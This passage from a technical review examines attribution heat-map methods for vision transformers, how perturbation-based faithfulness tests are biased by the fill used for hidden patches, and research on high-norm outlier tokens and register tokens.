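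The finding may not hold for every model. In DETR, an object detector, 1,025 of the weighted values were 1 or more, although the mean was even smaller than in ViT-Base. Cui and Fan conclude that existing applications of GAE may need to be re-examined, but they did not redo any.

Their alternative, Cumulative Asset Holdings, is less convincing than their criticism. It applies integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, at the input of every attention block. It then sums each patch position's scores over all blocks. They compare the tokens to members of a clan who trade a fixed sum of money until the CLS token owns it all. But the sum over blocks favours patches that hold their share for longer. If one patch passes its information to the CLS token in layer 2 and an equally important patch does so in layer 11, the second patch's score is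 counted many more times. Cui and Fan think that tests which remove parts of an image are flawed, and they judge their method only by the numerical error of the integrated gradients, which shows how accurate the calculation is but not whether its result answers the user's question.

### What "Grad-CAM" means for a vision transformer

Grad-CAM is the usual alternative to these methods, and several of the repairs incorporate it. It was designed for convolutional networks, where each layer produces a stack of spatial maps called channels. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel, sums the channels weighted by these averages, and keeps the positive part. It explains one chosen layer and does not carry relevance from layer to layer.

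A vision transformer has no such channels, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM has to choose a substitute. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) identified six candidates in each layer, including the normalised tokens, the attention matrices and the output of the MLP block. The gradients can be taken from the CLS token or averaged over the patches, which already gives 144 possible maps for the 12 layers of a ViT-B/16. On a picture of a terrier, some of these maps highlighted the dog, others the surroundings, and a few looked almost like the negative of the expected map. Patch-averaged maps from the last layer were nearly blank, because the classifier reads only the CLS token. This demonstration on one picture does not establish which version is most faithful.

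Wall and colleagues then read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. For the method, 101 of them cited only versions designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited no source. Only 26 papers justified the adaptation or explicitly relied on another paper that did, and these 26 contained 13 distinct versions. The sample came from selected open-access venues, so the proportions may not hold for the whole literature.

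In 135 of the papers, the heat map was only an illustration. In another 23, the system used the heat map, for example to propose an object's outline, so the choice of version could change the results.

The ambiguity also affects claims that a new method beats Grad-CAM. Chefer and colleagues compared GAE with a version of Grad-CAM that uses the attention heads of the last layer in place of channels. They had introduced this version in earlier work, calling it the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM. Wall and colleagues point out that this choice is heuristic. Outperforming this version shows only that a method beats one of the 13 versions.

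### GradSkip and the two fixed assumptions

In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) tried to replace rollout's two fixed assumptions, that all attention heads count equally and that attention and the residual stream contribute equally. Their method, GradSkip, is named after residual connections, also known as skip connections, and does not skip any layers.

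GradSkip gives each head a weight made up of two equal parts. One part measures how strongly the head attends to tokens with large gradients, and drops to zero for heads below a quarter of the layer's highest value. The other is the Gini coefficient of the head's attention weights, a measure of inequality that is high when a head concentrates on a few tokens. The method then passes relevance backward:

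$$R^{\ell-1} = \beta\,\tilde{W}^\top R^\ell + (1-\beta)\,R^\ell$$

Here $\tilde{W}$ is the weighted attention matrix, and $\beta$ is the share of relevance that passes through the attention path. GradSkip computes $\beta$ separately for each layer and image. It multiplies the gradient by the block's output and by its input, then compares the sizes of the two products.

The experiments support the concern about heads. Compared with using all heads, using only the quarter with the most concentrated attention raised a faithfulness score by 0.26 on average, while using only the least concentrated quarter lowered it by 0.09. The spread was wide, around 0.2 in both cases, so concentration is a useful but unreliable sign of whether a head will help.

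The treatment of the residual stream is harder to assess. Buratti and colleagues write that a block that leaves its tokens mostly unchanged will contribute little, because most relevance will take the residual path. Their formula does not quite do this. If a block's output equals its input, the two quantities being compared are the same and $\beta$ is 0.5, which is the fixed split used in rollout. The reported ablations vary only the head weights, so they do not show whether the adaptive split helps.

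On 5,000 ImageNet images and ViT-Base, GradSkip scored 0.45 on a test that adds and removes pixels in order of relevance. MUTEX, which finds maps by masking parts of the image, scored 0.43, and Chefer and colleagues' earlier method scored 0.29. GradSkip's clearest advantage is that it needed only 69 billion operations per map, against about 1,000 billion for MUTEX. Its lead over MUTEX in score depends on careful tuning. Splitting the head weight 25% and 75% between its two parts, instead of equally, lowered the score to 0.39 or 0.42, depending on which part counted more. The scores from the best tuning run are identical to those in the main comparison, and both used ImageNet validation images, so some images may have been used for both tuning and testing.

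GradSkip also leaves out the CLS token, which Buratti and colleagues acknowledge may discard useful information in standard vision transformers. The omission may be a deeper problem when a classifier reads only the CLS token, because the method starts from the gradients of the patch tokens in the last layer, and these are then zero at the end of the last block. An implementation has to take the gradients from an earlier point, and the formulas do not specify which. The developers plan to release their code after publication.

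### Do better maps need propagation?

In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) combine rollout with Grad-CAM. Their method (DAP) computes a Grad-CAM map and rescales its patch scores to range from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each entry of the attention matrix by the scores of the two tokens involved, makes each row sum to one, and proceeds as in rollout. They note that the receiving token's score cancels out when the rows are rescaled. The method therefore lets information leave a patch only to the extent that Grad-CAM marked it as relevant.

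The same three researchers had tried a milder fix in *GMAR* (2025), which uses gradients to weight whole heads before rollout. In their new comparison, on 800 ImageNet images from 200 classes, GMAR did no better than plain rollout. They also tested AGCAM, which combines gradients with attention, and *LeGrad* (2024), by Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues. LeGrad takes the gradient with respect to each layer's attention maps and combines the results across layers without propagating relevance through the attention matrices.

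In the table below, "confidence kept" is the share of its original confidence that the model keeps when only the top 10% of patches are visible. "Class sensitivity" is zero when a method gives the same map for two different classes. Each cell shows ViT-B first and ViT-L second.

| Method | Propagates through attention | Confidence kept | Class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | yes | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
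| GMAR | yes | 0.27 / 0.29 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Chefer and colleagues' earlier method | yes | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | no | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.36 |
| AGCAM | no | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| LeGrad | no | 0.65 / 0.77 | 0.15 / 0.13 |
| DAP | yes | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.26 / 0.36 |

DAP improves greatly on rollout in these larger models, but in the smallest model, ViT-Tiny, it kept slightly less confidence than rollout. Most of the improvement comes from Grad-CAM. In an ablation, Jo and colleagues ran ordinary rollout and multiplied the finished map by the Grad-CAM scores. On ViT-B, this kept 0.629 of the confidence, against 0.633 for the full method, and class sensitivity was 0.252, against 0.259. Changing the propagation therefore added almost nothing to these two scores.

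Jo and colleagues reply with another measure, which compares the maps from intermediate layers with the final map. The full method scored 0.865 and the simpler version −0.134, which they take as evidence that decision cues should be part of the propagation. But applying the same Grad-CAM scores at every layer will make the layers' maps look alike, whether or not the network's decision develops that way. In their main comparison, the full method also scored only 0.103 on the same measure with the same model, and they do not explain the difference.

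Both this comparison and GradSkip's included Chefer and colleagues' earlier method but not GAE, so neither shows that the repairs improve on GAE.

SkipPLUS, a related method, leaves out the first few layers to get better maps. Cui and Fan's analysis suggests why this does little harm. If a map is in effect a sum over layers, dropping a layer removes only that layer's term. A map that truly traced the flow through the layers would have to assume, once the early ones were dropped, that each patch token still contains only its own patch when the remaining layers begin. That assumption is doubtful for vision transformers, since some heads in the lowest layers already attend across most of the image. Outlier tokens, whose content has little to do with their positions, can also add noise to such maps.

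Researchers differ in how much they claim for these methods. Abnar and Zuidema offered rollout as a tool for visualisation and debugging, and warned that it rests on "many simplifying assumptions". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies rollout to transformers that predict a number, uses "information flow" to mean only what the rollout matrix encodes, not the exact changes in the hidden states. Jo and colleagues go further and claim that their maps balance sensitivity to the class with faithfulness to the attention structure.

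LeGrad's results weaken the case for the stronger claim, because it kept more confidence than DAP on both models without following attention from layer to layer. The published tests cannot settle the matter, because they measure only whether a method ranks the right patches, either by hiding or revealing parts of the image or by comparing the map with the position of an object. Testing a claim about flow would require intervening inside the network. If a method assigns high relevance to the route from a wheel through a neighbouring patch to the CLS token, then blocking attention along that route should lower the class score more than blocking a route with low relevance.

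## Testing whether a heat map is right

The comparisons of GradSkip, DAP and competing methods used tests that hide or reveal parts of an image and record how the model's output changes. Researchers still usually rank heat maps this way. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for instance, uses several such tests to compare methods on a ViT-B/16. The tests run automatically and need no human labels, but their results depend on what the researcher puts in place of the hidden patches.

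### The deletion test, step by step

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a photograph shows a terrier. For simplicity, suppose also that each of five equal regions of the photograph adds a fixed amount to that confidence: the head 0.40, the body 0.25, the legs 0.15, the grass 0.10 and the sky 0. Map A ranks the regions in this order, while map B ranks them grass, head, sky, body, legs. The deletion test removes the regions in each map's order and records the confidence after each removal.

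| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

The last column is the area under the curve. Each step covers a fifth of the image, so the area is 0.2 times the sum of the six values, with the first and last at half weight. A lower area is better, because following a good map's order removes the evidence early. Random orders would give 0.45 on average, so map B is barely better than chance.

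The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the regions back, most important first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Here map A scores 0.64 and map B scores 0.46. Other versions remove the least important regions first, or subtract one area from another.

The areas are comparable only between maps of the same model. If a second classifier were half as confident throughout, map A's area would fall to 0.13 even though the map was no better. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore normalises the curves before comparing models.

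### Why a black patch misleads

The test has to replace the pixels it removes from a photograph with something, often black. Suppose a black rectangle in the grass looks like the mouth of a tunnel, and the terrier classifier's confidence drops to 0.40 at map B's first step, then to 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. Map B now has an area of 0.24 and beats map A, although the grass contributed only 0.10 to the original decision.

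Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect, which they call missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) classified it as things like a crossword puzzle or cliff dwelling. This happened whether the black squares covered the most important regions, the least important ones or a random selection. When they blacked out a random half of every image, the network's predictions shifted towards a few classes, including maze and carton.

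This made the deletion test useless for the ResNet. For each image, Jain and colleagues compared a random map with three maps made by LIME, which scores regions by switching them on and off. The three LIME maps came from the ResNet itself, a copy trained with a different random seed, and a small vision transformer. Removing the top regions changed the ResNet's answers at roughly the same rate for all four maps.

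Masking can also distort a vision transformer's predictions if the masked patches are filled with black. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on brain scans. The model correctly detected a tumour in one full scan, but classified the same scan as healthy after they masked irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible.

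They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on full images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model calls half of the full scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

and it is zero if the frequencies stay the same. The measure can't separate bias from real loss of evidence, because "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the mask covers the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues report, however, that the drift persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

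### Other colours, missing tokens and corrected outputs

A simple remedy is to fill the hole with the average colour of the image or dataset. This avoids stark black shapes but doesn't make the fill neutral. In a model that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, replacing a pixel of brightness $x$ and weight $w$ with a fill of brightness $g$ lowers the score by $w(x-g)$. A black fill ($g=0$) lowers the score by 1.2 for a pixel with brightness 0.6 and weight 2, and by 0.9 for a pixel with brightness 0.9 and weight 1. A mid-grey fill ($g=0.5$) lowers it by 0.2 and 0.4. Even in this simple model, the choice of fill changes which pixel appears to matter more.

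Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, make this argument in general form. They prove that in linear models with a black fill, methods that multiply the gradient by the input get the best possible deletion score. They also claim that plain gradients score best if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1, but that proof seems to have the direction wrong. Such noise raises the model's score on average in proportion to each pixel's weight, so disturbing the pixels with the smallest weights first gives the lowest area under the deletion curve. Either way, the best order depends on the fill.

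Experiments by Picard and colleagues support the same conclusion for real networks. They computed 6,000 explanations on a vision transformer and scored them with nine fills, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods changed with the fill about as much as it had for a ResNet-50. The insertion ranking was somewhat more stable than the deletion ranking, but less stable than it had been for the ResNet. They plot the rankings but don't give a single number for how much they disagree.

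Insertion is stable, but on average about 80% of its score came from images that were far from the training data, as measured by the network's own activations. The test begins with an image made only of fill, so maps score higher if they quickly make this image resemble the training data. Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off among the existing fills, because those that removed more information produced stranger images. They propose generating a fill for each model by adjusting an image until the activations entering the classifier are close to zero. This gave a better balance, but it makes the test depend on an optimisation that may not find the best image.

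Vision transformers allow a more direct solution, because attention works with any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the patches they wanted to hide. Their small vision transformer kept most of its answers even with large parts of the image gone. The test also distinguished between the four LIME maps. Hiding patches according to the model's own map changed its answers fastest, followed by the map from its retrained copy, while using the random map or the ResNet's map had little effect. Retraining with half of the patches missing helped the ResNet considerably but made little difference to the vision transformer. ViT Shapley, an explanation method covered by Kashefi and colleagues, hides patches similarly, by blocking attention to them.

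Discarding tokens probably still causes some missingness bias, although *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that it causes none. Jain and colleagues' main comparison changed both the architecture and the removal method, so the two effects are hard to separate. The remaining tokens also keep their position vectors, so if a dog's tokens are discarded, its outline is still available to the network. A model trained only on complete images has also never processed a partial set of tokens.

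Sridhar and colleagues propose a repair that needs less computation, MCal, which corrects the network's output without changing the network. MCal multiplies the class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each. They train it so that the corrected answer for a masked image matches the network's answer for the full image. MCal has 6 parameters for two classes but about a million for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, where they recommend a simpler version to avoid overfitting. On the brain scans, LIME and another method, SHAP, identified important regions more accurately with the correction.

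MCal's training target is a weakness for the deletion test because it remains "tumour" even when the mask hides the tumour. MCal may therefore learn to cancel drops in confidence that reflect lost evidence. Also, the resulting map explains the corrected model, which is not exactly the one a hospital would use.

### Filling the gaps with plausible content

Inpainting replaces the hidden region with realistic content from an image generator. Badisa and Channappayya (2024) used inpainting to build a test for vision transformers in *Inpainting the Gaps*. They used PartImageNet, a subset of ImageNet in which people have outlined the parts of each object, and removed whole parts instead of patches. They removed up to 32 combinations of parts per image and filled the holes with a generator called MI-GAN. They chose MI-GAN over five other generators partly because some of the others, such as LaMa,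 redrew the missing part instead of filling the hole with background, as the test required.

The inpainted images were closer to the original dataset than the masked images were. Masking also leaves a silhouette of the missing part, while inpainting can fill the gap to match the background. The table below gives the area under the accuracy curve for five of the eight maps tested. The first number in each cell is the score when the most important parts are removed first, and the second is the score when the least important are removed first. For a good map, the second number should be clearly higher. ViT-DINO was trained without labels, and ViT-MAE was trained to reconstruct hidden patches.

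| Method | ViT-Base | ViT-DINO | ViT-MAE | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.4 / 25.8 | 21.4 / 26.9 | 28.8 / 26.7 | 24.1 / 23.9 |
| Rollout | 22.7 / 25.4 | 22.0 / 24.6 | 28.1 / 27.8 | 22.2 / 24.6 |
| Chefer and colleagues' earlier method | 23.0 / 27.2 | 21.6 / 22.4 | 26.9 / 27.0 | 23.1 / 25.2 |
| GAE | 23.5 / 26.0 | 19.9 / 27.7 | 26.8 / 27.1 | 22.8 / 26.2 |
| Beyond Intuition (head version) | 22.3 / 26.9 | 20.5 / 26.8 | 25.6 / 31.6 | 23.8 / 24.7 |

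Badisa and Channappayya call GAE and Beyond Intuition, a method that approximates each token's contribution, the most consistent methods. Their results support only a weak version of this claim. On ViT-MAE, GAE's scores for removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked parts differ by 0.3, so removing the highest-ranked parts did hardly more damage. With raw attention, removing the lowest-ranked parts of that model's input did more damage. Chefer and colleagues' earlier method had the best score of all eight for removing the least important parts on ViT-Base, but the worst on ViT-DINO.

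A separate measure correlates each part's importance in the map with the effect of removing only that part. For GAE, the reported scores correspond to an average rank correlation of 0.42 on ViT-Base and 0.73 on ViT-DINO. Another measure checks whether removing the important parts changes the answer. Its reported scores may contain a copying error, because three of the eight methods have identical scores to two decimal places on ViT-DINO and ViT-Large.

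Another limitation of the design is that a map gets no credit for correctly highlighting the background, because the removable regions are parts of the labelled object.

A year later, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, changed what the generator paints. If the model's answer is "terrier" and its second choice is "beagle", they ask Stable Diffusion to paint a beagle into the top-ranked patches. The map succeeds if the answer changes to "beagle", with a correction based on where the evidence for the new answer lies. A change to any other answer, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count. They repaint between 10% and 50% of the image, because the generator often adds another object when the area is larger. An added object could also change the answer when the area is smaller, in which case the test would favour maps that mark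 one compact area.

The researchers checked the test by measuring how far real maps scored from random ones after rescaling. On a ViT-B/16, the average distance was 0.19 with deleted pixels, 0.54 with the mean colour and 0.57 with their inpainting, which uses a large image generator. The mean colour therefore worked almost as well as inpainting on this model. On VGG, a convolutional network, the mean colour reached only 0.10, against 0.55 for inpainting. A test that separates real maps from random ones can still rank the real ones in the wrong order.

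Picard and colleagues object to inpainting in principle. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, a faithful map ranks the snow as most important. When the test removes the snow, the generator fills the hole with more snow, so the classifier's confidence stays high and the faithful map fails the test.

The choice of generator also adds uncertainty. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tried four generators for explaining a seal detector, and LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills. The researchers chose Stable Diffusion by looking at the results, and Badisa and Channappayya had also relied partly on visual comparison. Cohen and colleagues excluded almost 300 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for their vision transformer because Stable Diffusion could not draw them recognisably enough.

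### How much the tests disagree

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, identify two other problems with deletion. It removes regions cumulatively, so the last region is removed only after all the others and its own effect is never measured. It also uses only the order of the scores, not their size. Their measure, SaCo, replaces one group of pixels at a time with the image's mean value and compares the groups in pairs. If the higher-scoring group has at least as much effect as the other, SaCo adds the difference between their scores to a total. Otherwise, it subtracts the difference. It then divides the total by the sum of all the differences, which gives a value between −1 and 1, where higher is better.

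In the terrier example, map A gets 1. If map B gives the grass, head, sky, body and legs scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the favourable and unfavourable differences both add up to 0.90, and map B gets 0. But removing one group at a time can miss redundant evidence. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the classifier, hiding one changes nothing.

Wu and colleagues applied SaCo and four common measures to ten explanation methods, three vision transformers and three datasets. SaCo's rank correlation with each of the common measures was only 0.18 to 0.22. The four common measures agreed better with one another, but their average correlation was only 0.48. They also failed to distinguish some advanced explanation methods from random maps. The low correlations show that the measures assess different things, but not which measure is right.

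In more recent comparisons, too, the better method can depend on the order in which patches are removed. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) set the 196 patches of ImageNet images to zero one by one. When the most important patches were removed first, where a lower score is better, AGCAM scored 0.161 and the study's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.165. When the least important were removed first, where a higher score is better, BiCAM scored 0.548 and AGCAM 0.530. These differences are small, but researchers often claim that a new method is better based on margins of this size. In Badisa and Channappayya's data for ViT-Base, the two removal orders rank the eight maps differently, with a correlation of 0.38 between the rankings. Rollout comes second in one and seventh in the other.

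Some researchers subtract one area from the other, hoping for a more stable score. Picard and colleagues tested this with ten fills and twelve methods on a ResNet, and found that the ranking of the methods still depended on the fill.

A 2025 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, found that insertion, deletion and two other measures usually rank heat-map methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that can outscore leading methods on existing measures. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a map is right unless absurd and random maps score low on the same test.

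### Overlap with the labelled object

Another common approach compares the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. The energy-based pointing game measures the share of the map's total score that lies inside the box. *DAVE* (2026) reports this measure on ImageNet boxes, along with pixel deletion. Segmentation scores are based on a similar comparison with exact outlines.

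These measures show whether the map matches people's judgement of where the object is. For the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful map might put 10% of its score inside a box around the dog, while a map that wrongly highlighted the dog could put 80% there. If the box covers 30% of the image, a uniform map would get 30% without using the model at all, and a map that always marked the centre would often do better.

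In *FovEx*, Panda, Vilas and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that good localisation may not imply a good explanation, but they include the localisation score because it can help identify patterns the model has learned. This is reasonable if the score is used as a description. A low score could reveal that a model relies on the background, but only if other evidence shows that the map is faithful.

The grid pointing game, which *DAVE* also uses, is less vulnerable to this objection. It combines pictures of different classes into a mosaic and checks how much of the map for "husky" falls on the husky picture. That picture includes the snow around the dog, so a map that highlights the snow still scores well. The test can't show which part of the picture mattered, and the mosaic is unlike the images the model was trained on.

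### Tests with a known answer

The disagreements persist because nobody knows which patches a trained network used. One solution is to create a case where this is known, as in the toy network that exposed rollout's error.

FunnyBirds, as Badisa and Channappayya describe it, does something similar with synthetic images. Its training set includes birds with missing parts, so an image with a part removed during the test is not unfamiliar to the model. But researchers have to train a new model on these images, and it is unclear whether a method that works on them will work on photographs. Jain and colleagues mention a related approach by Zhou and colleagues, who modify a dataset so that a model can reach high accuracy only by relying on features chosen in advance. A heat map for such a model should highlight those features. This tests the map on a real network, though one with an unusually simple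 strategy.

A weaker test checks only whether a map changes when it should. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that randomises a network's weights layer by layer until nothing it has learned remains. Some methods still produce coherent, plausible maps, which resemble edge detection more than an explanation. A method that fails this test is unsuitable for explaining what a model has learned, but passing it does not show that the method's maps are correct.

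### What user studies have measured

Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people which of two maps best matched the image and the model's answer, and collected 656 responses. They selected images for which their inpainting test and an older test gave different maps the better score. Participants strongly preferred the map that scored better on the inpainting test, and largely agreed with one another. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a map can be both faithful and plausible.

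The study provides evidence only for plausibility. Participants didn't know what the model had used, so they could judge a map only by what they would have looked at themselves. If a model relied on snow, they would probably choose the wrong map.

Panda and colleagues compared heat maps with human gaze. On a standard measure of agreement with eye movements, their method, FovEx, scored 14% higher than RISE, which masks random parts of the image, and 203% higher than Grad-CAM. But some of this agreement comes from FovEx's design, since it builds its maps from simulated eye fixations with blurred surroundings, and where people look doesn't determine which parts of an image a network uses.

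Neither study tested whether heat maps help people predict a model's behaviour. Colin and colleagues proposed such a test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, but the studies that rank heat maps for vision transformers have mostly relied on automatic scores. For the husky classifier, one could show one group of participants the images, the model's answers and the heat maps, show another group only the images and answers, and ask both how the model will classify a wolf in the snow. If the maps are useful, the first group should be more likely to predict "husky".

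## Patches that lose their local content, and register tokens

Heat maps that follow tokens through the network rely on each patch token still describing its own region. In many vision transformers, a few patch tokens stop doing so. Partway through the network, their vectors grow to about ten times the usual length and then attract much of the attention, even though the tokens cover empty background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) analysed these outlier tokens and removed them by retraining the models with extra tokens. Other researchers have since found neurons that produce the outliers, but disagree about what the outliers do for the network.

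### Long vectors on plain background

The investigation began when LOST, a method that locates objects without labels, was found to work well on features from DINO but poorly on those from its successor, DINOv2. The attention maps of DINOv2 contained bright spots in uniform areas of background.

Darcet and colleagues linked the spots to vector length. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a length between 0 and 100 at the output, but 2.37% were longer than 150, which would be about six of the 256 patches in a 224-pixel image. The long vectors separated from the rest around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

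The outliers tended to form on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, so the network could discard their content without losing much information. Linear probes suggested that the network did discard it. A probe for a token's position was right for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers, and its average error was 0.79 patches for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for outliers. Probes trained to reconstruct the patch's pixels also did worse on outliers.

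But the outliers contained more information about the whole image than ordinary tokens did. A classifier that identified the type of aircraft from a single token per image reached 17.1% accuracy with ordinary tokens, 79.1% with outliers and 87.3% with the CLS token. The outliers' advantage was much smaller on ImageNet, where ordinary tokens gave 65.8% and outliers 69.0%.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes support only the storage part of this hypothesis, because a probe can read information that the network never uses, as happened with Huang and Chang's counting model.

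Content only partly determines where outliers form. They are more common near the edges of the image, which Darcet and colleagues attribute to people placing their subjects in the centre. But in the official DINOv2, outliers also clustered in vertical stripes across the patch grid. The researchers traced the stripes to how the training code resized the position vectors, and changing the resizing removed them.

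### Training with registers

As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues added register tokens to the sequence, each with a learned starting vector, and discarded them at the output. Four registers increase computation by less than 2%, but the model has to be retrained from scratch.

Retraining DeiT-III (a supervised model), OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with registers removed the outliers from the patch tokens of all three. In DINOv2, all the long vectors were now in the registers. A probe on the register of a one-register model identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from outlier patches in the same model trained without a register. The scores of the CLS token and the ordinary patches barely changed. The registers had apparently taken over the outliers' role.

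With registers, LOST's score for DINOv2 on a standard set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4, still below DINO's 61.9. DeiT-III improved from 11.7 to 27.1, but OpenCLIP fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. For OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues had run LOST on the value vectors from the attention heads, and they found that the outliers were invisible there even without registers, which probably explains why it didn't improve. The matrix that computes the values seems to cancel the component that makes these tokens long. They didn't explain why, but the cancellation is relevant to later theories because a head that attends to a token with a value near zero adds almost nothing.

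### A handful of neurons

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the component that makes the vectors long. They ran OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded the length of the longest patch token after every attention block and every MLP block. The length jumped after the MLP block of layer 6. The CLS token began to attend strongly to single patches only after this jump.

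An MLP block computes a few thousand intermediate numbers for each token, the activations of its neurons, and uses them to weight fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b + \sum_n a_n(x)\,w_n$$

Here $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ for token $x$, and $w_n$ and $b$ are the same for every token and image. A very high activation therefore adds a long vector in a fixed direction. At outlier positions in layer 6, fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations, and most of the others were near zero. The same few neurons were active at every outlier position in an image and almost nowhere else. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons.

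To test whether these neurons cause the outliers, they used a procedure that finds the neurons automatically and then moves their activity:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch token longer than 75 as an outlier.
2. For each neuron in the layers up to the point where outliers form, average its activation over the marked positions.
3. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.
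4. In a new run, copy each neuron's highest activation to a chosen position and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

The chosen patch became the outlier and attracted the CLS token's attention, while the original outliers disappeared. The same intervention on random neurons had little effect. Jiang and colleagues also arranged the outliers in the shape of a heart, and moved outliers onto misleading text to hide it from the model.

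This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between neurons and outliers. If fewer than ten neurons supply most of the extra length, that part of the vector lies along fewer than ten directions, which are the same for every image, so it can hold very little information about the image. The global information that probes find in outliers must therefore have come mostly from elsewhere, presumably through attention.

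### Registers without retraining

The outliers can be moved to any position, including one outside the image. Jiang and colleagues added a token of zeros to the sequence and copied the register neurons' activations to it. This token, called a test-time register, needs no training. After the change, the patch tokens no longer contained outliers, and the added token had a large norm.

They then trained linear classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2 ViT-L/14. On ImageNet, accuracy was 85.6% with the CLS token, 84.5% with an outlier token and 73.3% with a central patch. A trained register, from a separately trained version of the model, gave 83.1%, and a test-time register gave 84.5%.

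The last figure is remarkable because the added token has no patch of its own and the model never encountered such a token in training, so all its information about the image came through attention. This suggests that becoming an outlier makes a token gather global information, regardless of its position. A useful comparison would be how well the blank token performs without the copied activations, since any token that attends to the whole image may pick up the image's class.

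A test-time register raised LOST's score for DINOv2 from 32.2 to 53.8, compared with 56.2 for trained registers. OpenCLIP's score again hardly changed (30.8 to 30.9), but its attention maps improved. When Jiang and colleagues used them to outline the main object, the average overlap with the true outlines rose from 34.7% to 40.0%.

The outliers were also necessary. Setting the register neurons to zero lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, while moving their activity to the blank token left accuracy unchanged at 71.3%.

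The drop in accuracy shows that later layers depend on a long vector being present, which is a weaker claim than Darcet and colleagues' hypothesis about memory. It doesn't show that the network needs information stored in the outliers. Jiang and colleagues also report that the outliers can take the form of either a token or a bias in the attention layers, and a fixed bias contains nothing about the particular picture.

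### Do outliers carry texture?

Varma, Rufail and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (October 2026). They trained two sparse autoencoders to extract features from layer 8 of DINOv2-small, one on the registers of the version with registers and the other on the outliers of the version without them. Gemma 3, a language model that accepts images, then captioned the patches that most activated each feature. The captions for register features mostly described high-level concepts, while those for outlier features described background and texture. Varma and colleagues propose that outliers serve as a "texture sink".

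The captions are weak evidence for this. Outliers form on plain background, so pictures of the patches beneath them will show plain background whatever the tokens contain. Darcet and colleagues' probes had already suggested that outliers in the largest DINOv2 retain little information about their own patches. Varma and colleagues found similar groupings when they projected the activations into CLIP's embedding space, but this comparison does not test whether the network uses the features for texture.

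In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) provide evidence from CLIP against the texture reading. They cropped each image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, so that most patches contained exactly the same pixels in both. The outliers jumped to other parts of the image, although they should have stayed with the same patches if they carried those patches' texture. In CLIP-B/16, the attention to outliers had to move 5.4 patches on average to match between crops, compared with 2.5 for the attention to other patches. Part of this gap may arise because there are few outliers, so a single jump moves a large share of the attention to them. But the jumps still show that a patch's content doesn't determine whether it becomes an outlier.

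Varma and colleagues ran ablations that at first look more decisive. They set the five most active features to zero and measured the drop in cosine similarity between the model's original and altered representations.

| Autoencoder trained on | Drop, five most active features | Drop, five least active features |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| Outliers | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
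| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

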